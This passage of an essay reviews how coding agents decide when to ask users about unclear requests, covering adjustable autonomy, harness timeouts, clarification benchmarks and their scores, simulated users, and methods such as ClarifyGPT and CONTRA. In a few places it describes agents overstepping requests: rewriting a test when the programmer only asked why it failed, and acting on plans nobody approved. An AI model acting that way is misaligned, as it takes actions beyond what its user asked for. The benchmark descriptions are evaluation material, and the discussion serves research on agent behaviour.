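The agent can also go ahead with the disputed part if the programmer can easily discard the result. It might write its best guess on a separate branch, label it as provisional and leave the question open. If throwing away a wrong fix takes 10 minutes instead of 60, the expected loss from guessing falls from 18 minutes to three. Scerri and colleagues assumed that only one party controls a decision at a time, and left for future work the case where an agent decides and the user can reverse the decision. Version control already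 lets coding agents do this with files.

A programmer who runs several agents at once may have a queue of questions. Scerri and colleagues planned for each decision separately, but they point out that a person who is handed many decisions is less likely to reply promptly to any of them. An agent should therefore count the questions already waiting when it estimates how soon an answer will come.

Some products limit how long they wait for the user. Jules presents a plan before it writes code, but eventually approves the plan itself if the user navigates away, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a request to switch modes expires after 15 seconds, according to a reply in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*. If the user is in another window, the harness reports to the agent that the user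 rejected the switch, even though the user clicked nothing. Codex may have an optional timer, reportedly of 60 seconds, after which the harness can resolve a question without the user, according to Mercer (2026) in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a post on a software vendor's blog.

These short limits would cut off most replies if programmers behaved like the Elves' users. If replies came at a constant rate and took five minutes on average, about 5 per cent of people would answer within 15 seconds and 18 per cent within 60. A short limit is still defensible if the programmer is probably either watching the screen or gone for hours, and if the fallback is nearly as good as an answer. Cursor's fallback is poor for a request to enter plan mode, because an agent that stays out of plan mode can edit.

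To improve the fallback, Google added a second agent to Jules in January 2026 that criticises and refines any plan going ahead without a person's approval. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5 per cent reduction in task failures. The second agent can catch a bad plan, but it has no more information than the first about a decision the user hasn't made.

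### Levels of automation and of autonomy

Adjustable autonomy concerns who controls a particular decision at a particular moment. An older approach grades whole systems by how much they do without a person. In the 1970s, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale of this kind for the remote control of undersea vehicles. At the fifth level the machine acts if the person approves, and at the sixth the person has a limited time to veto before it acts. The coding agent Jules moves from the fifth level to the sixth when its user leaves the page.

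*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single scale of automation with four, one each for gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Designers can choose a different level for each. An agent might read the login code and diagnose the failure on its own, offer the programmer two possible fixes to choose from, and then apply the chosen one itself. Plan mode divides the work in a similar way on every request.

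Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A programmer who left reading the code to the agent may find it harder to choose between the two fixes. Models of this kind are more useful for describing a design than for predicting how people will perform with it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in realistic operating environments, agree with Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

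*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, instead defines its five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. The boundary between consultant and approver matters most for initiative because it separates clarifying questions from permission prompts. An agent treats the programmer as a consultant when it asks "Did you mean people to land on the dashboard?" and as an approver when it asks "May I update the test?" The essay leaves open when an agent should consult the user and how to stop approvers from agreeing to everything without looking.

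Feng and colleagues propose to measure an agent's autonomy level by running it on a set of tasks without help, then with more and more help from a standby user until it succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines its level. This method assumes the user has already decided what the task is. An agent that fixes the login test without help would reach the highest level, even if the programmer only wanted to know why the test failed.

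### What a single scale misses

A scale based on user involvement gives the same rating to an agent that reads fifty files, explains a test failure and stops, and to one that reads the same files and rewrites the test. Neither agent needs the user's involvement, but the second takes far more initiative.

The Elves show how an agent can be highly autonomous while leaving things alone. When Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for rescheduling a meeting, Friday planned to ask the most questions when the penalty was moderate. If the penalty was low, a mistake did little harm and Friday decided by itself. If it was very high, Friday could be confident that it shouldn't reschedule, and again didn't need to ask. Likewise, a coding agent that considers deleting old login records, but has little reason to believe the programmer wants them gone, can leave them in place and mention them in its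 report. Asking more as the stakes rise is therefore a poor rule where doing nothing is safe.

A level of autonomy also doesn't measure how much damage the agent could do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates autonomy, meaning who reviews and approves an action, from agency, meaning what the agent can reach and change. Whether an action can be undone is a matter of agency, because a deletion is just as permanent when a person has approved it. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies can use to manage risk, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels of autonomy, but an agent at a low level could still do serious harm if a person carelessly approved one action.

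Levels of autonomy also don't specify whether an agent should do anything, when, or in what form. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this choice the "activation problem". The options include asking, monitoring, deferring and deliberately holding back. In this purely theoretical paper, Ferreira argues that current agents are mostly good at working out what to do and how once they have a task. If the colleague who added the redirect is away until morning, the agent could explain the failure tonight and ask about a fix tomorrow, when somebody can answer.

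## Benchmark tests of whether agents ask when information is missing

Programmers seldom write down everything they want, and a good agent would notice when something important is missing. Researchers test whether agents do this by using benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. In most of these benchmarks, they remove some details from a complete task description and give those details to a simulated user, a language model or script that answers the agent's questions. They then compare how often the agent succeeds with the complete description, with the shortened one, and with the shortened one plus a chance to ask questions.

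In the login example, the complete request might be "The dashboard is right, so update the login test." The researchers would shorten this to "Fix the login test" and tell the simulated user that the dashboard is right. An agent would pass if it asked which page people should land on and acted on the answer, but fail if it restored the old redirect.

### Shortened bug reports

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarised each report, keeping the general problem but leaving out the details needed to solve it. It also played the user, answering only from the original report and otherwise replying that it didn't have the information. Six models worked on the reports in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and the projects' own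 tests checked their fixes.

Without an instruction to ask, the agents almost never did. The researchers therefore told them to ask, and Qwen 3 Coder often went straight to work even then, until they added a step in which it could do nothing except ask questions. The scores date from 2025:

| Model | Success rate with questions, as a share of its rate with complete reports | Reports where it obtained file locations | Fixed without file locations | Fixed with file locations |
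|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 12% | 61% | 67% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | – | 19% | 55% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 80% | 9% | 38% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 80% | 25% | 25% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 59% | 31% | 5% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 30% | 4% | 6% |

The 89 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 overstates the benefit of asking, because agents also fix some bugs from the summary alone. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), the first version of the same study, Haiku's success rate rose by 74 per cent when it could ask, the largest gain of any model, and reached nearly 80 per cent of its rate with complete reports. These figures imply that asking recovered only about 63 per cent of the success rate Haiku lost when details were missing. Sonnet 4 also took more steps when it could ask, averaging 75 compared with 65 when it couldn't.

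The researchers also tested whether agents could tell which reports called for questions. They gave each agent either a complete report or a summary, along with one of three instructions that differed in how strongly they encouraged questions. Under the strongest instruction, Sonnet 4 correctly decided whether to ask 89 per cent of the time. It asked about 3 per cent of the complete reports and failed to ask about 18 per cent of the summaries. Sonnet 3.5 reached 84 per cent under the middle instruction, but asked about 24 per cent of the complete reports. No other model did better than 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, Llama asked about almost everything once encouraged, and DeepSeek asked less as the encouragement grew stronger.

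This should have been an easy distinction, since the summaries repeated on average only about 18 per cent of the words in the originals. However, the scoring may have hurt careful agents, because the researchers looked for questions only in an agent's first three steps. An agent that read the code for longer before asking would have counted as silent. *Ask or Assume* used a similar set of shortened reports but had a separate agent look for missing information, and it reports a success rate of 69.4 per cent with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

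### Questions about behaviour and questions about files

Some of the agents' questions were about the program's behaviour, such as what exactly goes wrong or which inputs it should accept, and often only the user can answer these. Others were about where to find the files that needed changing, which an agent can discover by searching the project.

File locations helped the older models most. Sonnet 3.5 fixed 60 per cent of bugs with them and 38 per cent without, while for Sonnet 4 the difference was only six points. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with the locations, and the researchers found it searching for a file even after the user had given it the path. These comparisons are rough because the agents chose when to ask, and the bugs they asked about may have been easier or harder than the rest. The simulated user also had a list of the files to change, which many people who report a bug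 could not supply.

The two Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only for information they couldn't find there. DeepSeek and Qwen asked immediately, often about details they could have looked up, and some of DeepSeek's questions were too technical for the user to answer. Llama's questions were too general, such as whether any workarounds existed.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how much the agents learned by converting each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, before and after adding the user's answers, and calculating the distance between the two lists. Qwen 3 Coder scored 0.179 with about six questions per report, and Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 with about four. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku scored almost the same (0.136 and 0.135), but Sonnet 3.5 fixed 39.6 per cent of the bugs and Haiku fixed 26.8 per cent. The measure counts new information whether or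 not it affects the fix, so it is a weak guide to which questions were worth asking.

### Scoring the questions

A benchmark that scores only the finished code gives the same score to an agent that asks for missing information and one that guesses it correctly. It also doesn't penalise unnecessary questions. Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore also compare the agent's questions with a list of the missing information.

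*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 419 programming puzzles, each with one to three details deleted. In one example, "the square of A + B" could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. In each of up to six rounds, the model being tested either asks one question or writes the program. GPT-4o judges whether each question matches a deleted detail. If it does, the tested model receives the answer. If not, it is told that nothing is ambiguous on that point.

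Their main measure, the turn-discounted key question rate, rewards finding the missing details early. Let h be 1 for a question that uncovers a new missing detail and 0 for any other question. With n questions and K missing details:

rate = [h₁ / log₂ 2 + h₂ / log₂ 3 + … + hₙ / log₂ (n + 1)] ÷ [1 / log₂ 2 + … + 1 / log₂ (m + 1)]

Here m is the smaller of n and K, so the divisor is the best score possible with that many questions. If one detail is missing, a model scores 1 for uncovering it with its first question, 0.63 with its second and 0.5 with its third. But if two details are missing, a model that asks about one and guesses the other also scores 1, because the divisor covers only the question it asked. A second measure, optimal round adherence, partly corrects this. It equals exp(−(r − R)² / 2σ²), where r is the number of rounds the model used, R is the ideal number and σ is about 0.425R.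 The score is 1 when r equals R and 0.5 when r is off by half of R.

These scores are from July 2026, when some of the models were already at least a year old. Only GPT-5 ran with extended reasoning.

| Model | Key question rate | Round adherence | Questions per puzzle | Solved, complete description | Solved, details missing but questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 52.5% | 41.1% |
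| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.54 | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 47.5% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.23 | 2.22 | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.26 | 35.0% | 27.2% |

The puzzles lacked 1.65 details on average, and most models asked too few questions to cover them. Gemini asked more than enough questions, but many were irrelevant. When two details were missing, no model asked about both in more than 8 per cent of cases. The models were fairly good at noticing a missing unit or number of decimal places, but poor at noticing a missing rule for comparing items or breaking ties.

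The drop in puzzles solved is only approximate, because the scores for complete descriptions seem to cover 80 puzzles, not 419. Every one of those scores matches a whole number of puzzles out of 80 (48.8 per cent is 39 out of 80). The benchmark also includes 80 complete puzzles, which *CONTRA* uses to count how often a method asks when nothing is missing.

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, published in March, distinguish between three kinds of vagueness. They took 750 programming problems and made three versions of each, one without its goal, one without a technical condition, and one with a precise term replaced by a loose one such as "clean up". The simulated user follows a fixed script, so every agent that asks the same thing receives the same answer. The researchers measured the share of missing conditions that an agent recovered and how many rounds this took, then combined the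 two:

efficiency-adjusted recall = (1 / number of missing conditions) × sum of 1 / log₂ (t + 1) over the recovered conditions

Here t is the round in which the agent recovered a condition. This formula discounts for delay in the same way as the key question rate, but it divides by everything that was missing, so an agent can't get a full score by stopping early.

GPT-5-Coder did best, recovering 95 per cent of the conditions in an average of 1.5 rounds, for a combined score of 0.72. Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93 per cent in 1.9 rounds and scored 0.61. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64 per cent and took 2.4 rounds, because it tended to ask about one thing, wait for the answer, and then ask about another. Results depended heavily on the harness, with GPT-5 recovering 75 per cent of the conditions in Codex but only 40 per cent in Aider, another coding tool.

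These scores are much higher than those from ClarifyCodeBench, and the instructions probably explain some of the difference. Li, Wu and Chang encouraged every agent to ask, whereas Fang and colleagues left the model to decide whether a puzzle was ambiguous. Both studies found that models did worse when information was missing. In ClarEval, GPT-4o solved 89 per cent of the problems after clarification and 9 per cent without it. It had more trouble with loose terms than with missing goals or conditions.

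### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent can't always tell from the request that something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) puts three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half of them changes to software projects and half database queries. The gaps include missing values, vague requests and contradictions, and the agent can find many of them only by exploring. One query is for "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore and 11 per cent when it had only the request. This is good evidence for letting agents read before they ask.

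Their measure, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the questions uncover:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and uncovers four of five gaps has 80 per cent recall, 8 per cent precision and an Ask-F1 of 14.5 per cent.

In tests by Trinh and colleagues in April 2026, Opus 4.6 completed 91 per cent of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39 per cent when it had to decide for itself what to ask. On the software tasks, it fell from 69 to 9 per cent. GPT-5.4 fell from 86 to 17 per cent on the database tasks and from 67 to 1 per cent on the software tasks, largely because it asked about few of the gaps in the information. The falls are large partly because a task fails if even one gap stays open. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of uncovering each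 of four gaps would uncover all four 13 per cent of the time. The tests also included only tasks that models almost never completed without asking, so the results don't show how often programmers' requests contain gaps this serious.

Newer models do much better, so poor performance at asking was evidently not a fixed limit of language models. By late 2026, the top scores on the benchmark's leaderboard at Scale Labs were 79.7 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 66.9 for MuseSpark 1.3 and 65.3 for GPT-6 Astra. In April, no model had averaged more than about 44 across the two kinds of task, on either Ask-F1 or the percentage of tasks completed.

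### Paid software jobs and the newest models

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models on larger jobs in October 2026. They based 100 tasks on real commissions from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent inspects the starting files and can question a simulated client without limit. It then builds the software with no further help, and succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test. A separate copy of the agent, starting from the same conversation, is scored on its answers to questions about what the client wants. This second score is useful because an agent can receive an answer and still misunderstand it.

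GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks, 67 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60. For two cheaper models, the researchers varied what the agent could learn and when:

| Tasks passed | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions while coding | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

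Asking questions recovered 62 per cent of the loss for Luna and 52 per cent for GLM-5.3 Flash. Some of the benefit came from learning how the tests would call the program and what form its output should take. A freelancer would need these details too, but they are conventions rather than the client's preferences, so an agent could understand what the client wanted and still fail by guessing them wrong.

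Even the newest models stopped asking questions too soon. By the end of the conversation, the nine agents had obtained on average between 34 and 54 per cent of the requirements missing from the first request. They could work out some of the others from the files.

Both models did worse when they could keep asking during the work, which is surprising because they had more chances to learn. They also scored lower on the questions about what the client wanted. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that agents confuse old assumptions with new answers once they have written code based on those assumptions. Perhaps the agents also put off important questions because they knew they could ask later. This result fits Gulati and colleagues' finding that a missing goal does more harm the later the agent learns it. It doesn't conflict with the evidence for exploring first, because agents in both arrangements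 could read the files before asking anything. The best order seems to be to read, then ask, then write code, though some gaps will still appear only once the code is running.

### Whether better coders ask better questions

Fang and colleagues conclude that models that are good at coding are not necessarily good at asking questions. GPT-5 solved the most puzzles in their test but asked fewer than half as many questions as it needed. When they let Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason at length, it solved slightly more of the complete puzzles but asked slightly fewer questions about the incomplete ones. Qwen 3 Coder, the model that never asked a question, is about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at fixing fully described bugs.

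SWE-Clar seems to contradict this. Across its nine models, the score for understanding the client had a correlation of 0.89 with the share of tasks passed. But the agents had instructions to clarify the requirements, so a model's reluctance to ask mattered less. The two scores would also rise and fall together even if asking and coding were unrelated skills, because an agent that fails to learn a requirement will usually fail to build it.

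It would be fairer to compare understanding with how well each model codes when it has all the requirements, but Li, Wang and colleagues report both for only two models. Given all the requirements, Luna passed 75 per cent of tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 71, but Luna scored slightly lower for understanding after asking its own questions, at 71.8 against 73.2. These differences are too small to show how the two are related. On the evidence so far, strong coders probably make better use of a conversation, but their coding scores are a poor guide to whether they will start one.

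### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

All these results depend on the simulated user. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, checked four simulators against 89 recorded sessions in November 2026. At each point where the developer had replied to the agent, they gave a simulator the conversation so far and had it write the next reply. A language model then rated how similar the simulated reply was to the real one in content and style, and they converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. They also let the simulators direct new agents through the same work and counted the sessions in which a simulator made certain errors.

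| Simulator | Similarity, one reply | Similarity, three replies in a row | Sessions where it requested something too early | Sessions where it requested extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the user's goals, with no other guidance | 26 | 25 | 78% | 64% |
| Plays a terse colleague who reveals one requirement at a time (SWE-Interact) | 35 | 31 | 53% | 70% |
| Sends the developer's recorded messages when they fit (SWE-Together) | 51 | 40 | 13% | 45% |
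| Tracks what the developer wanted and what prompted each request (SWE-WhatIf) | 53 | 45 | 33% | 52% |

No simulator could score 100, since even the same developer would word a reply differently on another day, but the simulator given only a set of goals did badly. This simulator, the one most like the simulated user in Ambig-SWE, tended to state everything it wanted in its first messages, whereas real developers brought things up as the work went on. Vijayvargiya and colleagues guarded against this in Ambig-SWE by telling the simulated user to reply only to what the agent asked. The simulator that reused recorded messages often had nothing suitable to send when a new agent took a different route from the recorded one. In 96 per cent of sessions, it let the agent carry on at some point where the developer had stepped in.

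Kim and colleagues also showed 16 people simulations of themselves built from their own sessions. They marked 49 per cent of the replies as sounding like them, 38 per cent as partly like them and 13 per cent as not like them. Some found their simulation too formal, and three found that it kept insisting on a point they would have dropped.

The choice of user can change which agent performs best. Kim and colleagues ran 58 of the tasks with five models. GPT-6 Sol did best on tasks where the developer's first message was detailed, and Claude Opus 5.5 did best where it was brief. Each model attempted each task only once, so the order might change on another run, but a benchmark with one kind of user could easily favour one kind of agent.

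A simulated user can also be wrong about its own requirements. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked the simulated user's replies before the agent saw them and sent back 561 of 4,418. About 300 of those, a little over half, contained errors. Without such a check, a benchmark may occasionally mislead agents and count the resulting failures against them.

### Missing details and missing decisions

Removing details by hand or with a language model doesn't reproduce the way people leave them out. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real reports that reviewers had judged too vague, the real reports contained more error messages, code snippets and steps to reproduce the problem. Real reports like these give an agent more information, so it might reasonably ask less.

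Deleting a sentence may also remove nothing the model needs. In one puzzle from Fang and colleagues, a stack starts with 100 cards, each labelled 0, and the annotators deleted a sentence saying that the stack never runs out. The model's program started with an empty stack and crashed. The remaining text still gave the number of cards, so the model needed only to read it properly, though the researchers present this as a failure to ask.

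The larger limitation is that every simulated user has already decided what they want. In Ram and colleagues' terms, these benchmarks test whether an agent can recover an underexpressed intent, but none tests what it does when the intent is indeterminate. An agent would score well for asking "Should I change the test or the redirect?", although an undecided programmer couldn't answer. Tuning an agent to these benchmarks could therefore teach it to ask undecided users questions they can't yet answer.

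Asking questions also has fewer drawbacks in these tests than at work, because the simulated user replies at once, never gets annoyed and reads whatever the agent writes. Ask-F1 and the round-based measures do penalise needless questions, but the penalty is the same whether the user is at the screen or away. They also count any question outside the prepared list as needless, including sensible ones that the annotators didn't think of.

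Finally, in nearly all these tasks the user wants code, and the agent has to decide whether to ask a question before writing it. None of the benchmarks includes a request like "Why does the login test fail?", so an agent could score perfectly on all of them and still respond to that question by rewriting the test.

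## Ways for an agent to detect and state uncertainty about intent

An agent can ask about a gap in a request only if it notices the gap. To detect gaps, researchers have tried asking the model whether it is unsure, comparing programs it writes from the same request, and having a second agent look for missing information. An agent that finds a gap must then choose how to tell the user, and a question is only one option.

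### Asking the model whether it is unsure

The simplest method is a prompt. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the model rates how much the request leaves open, from 0 to 1, before each action. A score of 0 means exactly one solution is correct, and 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they haven't stated. If the score reaches a set threshold, the model must ask the user. The prompt also instructs the model to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option, which should stop it from asking about variable names.

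The model separately rates its confidence in the action it has chosen. This is useful because an agent can know what the user wants and still be unsure how to do it. But uncertainty about the request also depends on what the agent plans to do. If a user asks "Why does the login test fail?", there is almost no doubt that they want an explanation, but it is much less clear whether they want the agent to edit the test.

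Another prompt, from *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), has the agent keep a form. The agent decides what type of problem the user has, lists the details it needs to solve it, and fills them in as it reads the code and talks to the user. The agent can use any blanks to decide what to ask. This agent solved more problems on average than the others in the test, at the lowest average cost. But because it writes the form itself, it can leave out details it didn't think of.

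Models that decide for themselves when to ask tend to ask too little. *CONTRA* tested this on the incomplete puzzles of ClarifyCodeBench. GPT-5.5's questions were about a missing detail 59 per cent of the time, but they covered only 15 per cent of the missing details. Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions covered 32 per cent.

### Comparing programs written from the same request

Researchers can also judge whether a request is clear by looking at what a model does with it, instead of asking the model. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the programs a model writes for a request will behave alike if the request is clear and differently if it isn't.

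ClarifyGPT first has the model write some test inputs, including awkward ones. A script then creates many more by changing these slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The model writes 25 programs from the request, and ClarifyGPT runs them all on the same inputs. If the outputs all match, it treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. Otherwise, it groups the programs by their outputs, picks one at random from each group, and has the model work out why they differ and write questions for the user about the differences. The model then writes a final program using the user's answers.

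Using GPT-4, ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 short Python problems as ambiguous. After ten people answered its questions, the share of all the problems that GPT-4 solved rose from 71 to 81 per cent. However, these people had no intentions of their own and worked out their answers from the tests that the finished program had to pass, so they may have revealed more than an ordinary user would.

The same ten people judged 141 of the problems to be ambiguous, and the reported scores imply that ClarifyGPT had flagged 124 of them. That is impressive, although answering its questions may have influenced their judgement. The method cost about 25 times as much as writing one program, but still less than half a cent per problem with the cheaper ChatGPT model. A greater difficulty for coding agents is that the method doesn't suit programs that take complex inputs, such as images or files, or that return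 no value.

### Two readings of "add pagination"

Suppose a shop's website lists 45 orders on one page, and a programmer asks an agent to "add pagination" with 20 orders at a time. The programmer might want numbered pages, where the second page shows orders 21 to 40. Or they might want a "Load more" button that adds orders to the bottom of the list, so the page shows orders 1 to 40 after one click.

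ClarifyGPT would sample 25 programs and check what each shows after one step forward. Perhaps 18 show orders 21 to 40, four show 1 to 40, and three show 20 to 39 because of a counting mistake. Given these three groups, ClarifyGPT could usefully ask whether the next 20 orders should replace the first 20 or be added to them. But it might also ask whether the second page should repeat order 20, which nobody wants.

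Disagreement between programs therefore reflects both uncertainty about what the user wants and the model's own mistakes. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, separates these into specification uncertainty and model uncertainty, and looks for specification uncertainty in the parameters of the tools an agent can call.

Agreement among the sampled programs can also mislead. If the model writes a "Load more" button in only 2 per cent of its programs, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of the 25 samples will have one. ClarifyGPT would then treat the request as clear, even if the programmer wanted that button. The samples show how strongly the model favours one reading of the request, but users may intend another.

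### Comparing programs written for different answers

In *CONTRA* (October 2026), the model instead starts by listing possible questions, each with two plausible answers, and stops when two rounds in a row produce nothing new. It then discards questions that are unrelated to the program's behaviour or that the request already answers. To discard a question as already answered, it must cite the words that settle it.

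For each remaining question, the model writes three programs for each of the two possible answers, and CONTRA runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree on it. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input. After each user reply, the model reviews the remaining questions and either picks one or stops.

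In the pagination example, one candidate question is whether new orders should replace the old ones or appear below them. Two of the three "replace" programs show orders 21 to 40, and the third shows 20 to 39 because of a counting mistake, which the majority vote discards. All three "below" programs show orders 1 to 40. The outputs for the two answers differ, so CONTRA keeps the question. Another candidate is whether the code should number pages internally from 0 or from 1. Both answers show the same orders, so CONTRA drops the question. The inputs need to be well chosen, because a shop with only 15 orders would show the same list under either reading of the request.

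The researchers compared four methods on ClarifyCodeBench, allowing up to five questions per puzzle. These are averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and F1 combines the first two columns in the same way as Ask-F1:

| Method | Questions that uncovered a missing detail | Missing details uncovered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 42% | 19% | 25% |
| Ask or Assume | 33% | 24% | 27% |
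| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% | 20% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% | 41% |

ClarifyGPT's low score is consistent with its earlier success. Mu and colleagues measured whether it flagged the right problems, while this test measures whether each question was about the right detail. These puzzles are also harder, and models get many wrong even with complete descriptions, so more of the disagreement between programs probably comes from the models' mistakes.

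Running the programs contributed less to CONTRA's score than two of its other steps. With GPT-5-mini, F1 fell from 35 to 33 per cent without this step, to 29 without the check for questions that the request already answers, and to 27 without the reconsideration after each reply. Much of the benefit evidently comes from reading the request carefully and taking account of the user's replies.

Better questions also improved the finished programs only slightly. Compared with letting the model decide for itself, CONTRA raised the share of incomplete puzzles solved from 56.1 to 57.3 per cent with Gemini and from 62.5 to 64.6 per cent with GPT-5.5. A model can often guess a missing detail correctly, and it can still write a faulty program after learning the detail.

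Both methods rate a question by its effect on a program's output, so they could miss a choice that matters to the programmer but leaves the tested output unchanged, such as which library to depend on. Like the benchmarks, they assume that the user wants code.

### A second agent that looks for gaps

In *Ask or Assume*, Nicholas Edwards and Sebastian Schuster divide the work between two agents. One explores the project and writes code, while the other monitors it and looks for missing information. The idea is that an agent busy with a repair may overlook missing information that a second agent would notice.

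They tested this on shortened bug reports like those in Ambig-SWE. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article summarising the study's June revision, gives the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 54.8 per cent of the tasks when it couldn't ask anything, 61.2 per cent when a single agent both coded and asked, and 69.4 per cent with the second agent. With complete reports it solved 70.4 per cent, so using two agents recovered nearly all of the loss caused by the missing details. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, solved 61.6 per cent with one agent and 69.4 per cent with two.

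The pair of Claude agents asked questions on 69 per cent of the tasks, about three each time. On the tasks where they chose not to ask, they solved 77 per cent, and the agent that couldn't ask solved 78 per cent. The figures imply that on the other tasks, the agent that couldn't ask solved only about 44 per cent and the pair solved 66 per cent. The pair therefore mostly asked on tasks where guessing was likely to fail. Complete reports might still have helped on the tasks where they didn't ask, so some of the questions they skipped may have been worth asking.

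The Kimi agents asked questions on 87 per cent of the tasks and averaged 8.7 questions, but solved no more tasks overall. The success rate does not reflect the large difference in how tiresome the two would be to work with.

Adding the second agent also changed the timing of questions. An ordinary interactive agent asked 98 per cent of its questions early. The single Claude agent that had to watch for gaps while coding asked 44 per cent of its questions late, when it had probably already committed to an approach. The two agents together asked 42 per cent of their questions early and 43 per cent in the middle.

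In CONTRA's comparison, the same method was barely better than letting the model decide for itself. This may be because a short puzzle gives the second agent little to examine beyond the original text, whereas in a real project it also sees which files the first agent opens and what changes that agent plans to make.

### Questions, plans, assumptions and drafts

An agent that has noticed the two readings of "add pagination" can raise the matter in several ways:

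| Form | Example | What it costs the user | What it reveals | Help for an undecided user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking question | "How should pagination work?" | A reply, and a halt until they give it | That something is open, but not what the agent would do | Little, since they have no answer yet |
| Question with options | "Numbered pages or a 'Load more' button?" | A quick choice, but the work still halts | The readings the agent has considered | Some, if the list includes one they would like |
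| Plan to approve | "Add numbered pages, 20 orders each, and put the page number in the web address" | Reading the whole plan before work starts | Several guesses at once, among points already settled | Some, if the plan gives alternatives |
| Stated assumption, then work | "I assumed you wanted numbered pages" | A few seconds, plus any rework | The guess the agent has acted on | Little, unless it also names the alternative |
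| Draft or prototype | Both versions, on separate branches | Time to try them out | What each choice is like to use | The most, if they can easily discard it |

A question with options is better than an open one mainly because it shows the user what depends on the answer. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that asks several agents to make slow tools "asynchronous", so that other programs don't have to wait for them. One agent has each tool return a job number to check later. Another changes how programs call the tool but leaves them waiting, and a third has them expect a notification. Each version passes its own tests, but the versions don't work together. Asking "Should a call return the result or a job number?" would separate two of them, whereas a user asked "What do you mean by asynchronous?"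 might just repeat the word.

Wang and colleagues also propose keeping a record of the chosen reading and the rejected ones, so that an agent can make sense of a later request to "restore" something. In a small study, ten people used their system on their own projects and said they understood agents' changes more clearly and quickly. In a comparison with other ways of presenting the changes, scores for people's decisions were close to the maximum, which left little room to detect an improvement.

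Each guess is easier to miss in a plan that contains many. A programmer who reads "add numbered pages, 20 orders each" may check whether 20 is the right number and never consider a "Load more" button instead. The plan would be more useful if it marked numbered pages as a guess and listed the button as an alternative.

Drafts suit people who can't say what they want until they see it. *Asuka-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that build websites, starts from the observation that many requirements become clear only when people react to an intermediate result. One agent builds a site and another tries it in a browser. A model playing the user then turns the failures into feedback, such as a complaint that dragging a dial doesn't change the number beside it. The test measures how well agents repair a draft, but not whether drafts help people decide what they want, because the simulated feedback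 is based on requirements fixed in advance.

A draft is also useful only if the agent can rework it. In SWE-Interact, a Scale Labs benchmark in which a simulated user reveals requirements gradually, the best models solved a quarter of the tasks, compared with roughly half when they received all the requirements in one message. An agent should therefore keep a draft small. For pagination, it could show two rough versions of the order list before changing the search page or the database.

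### When a stated assumption saves time

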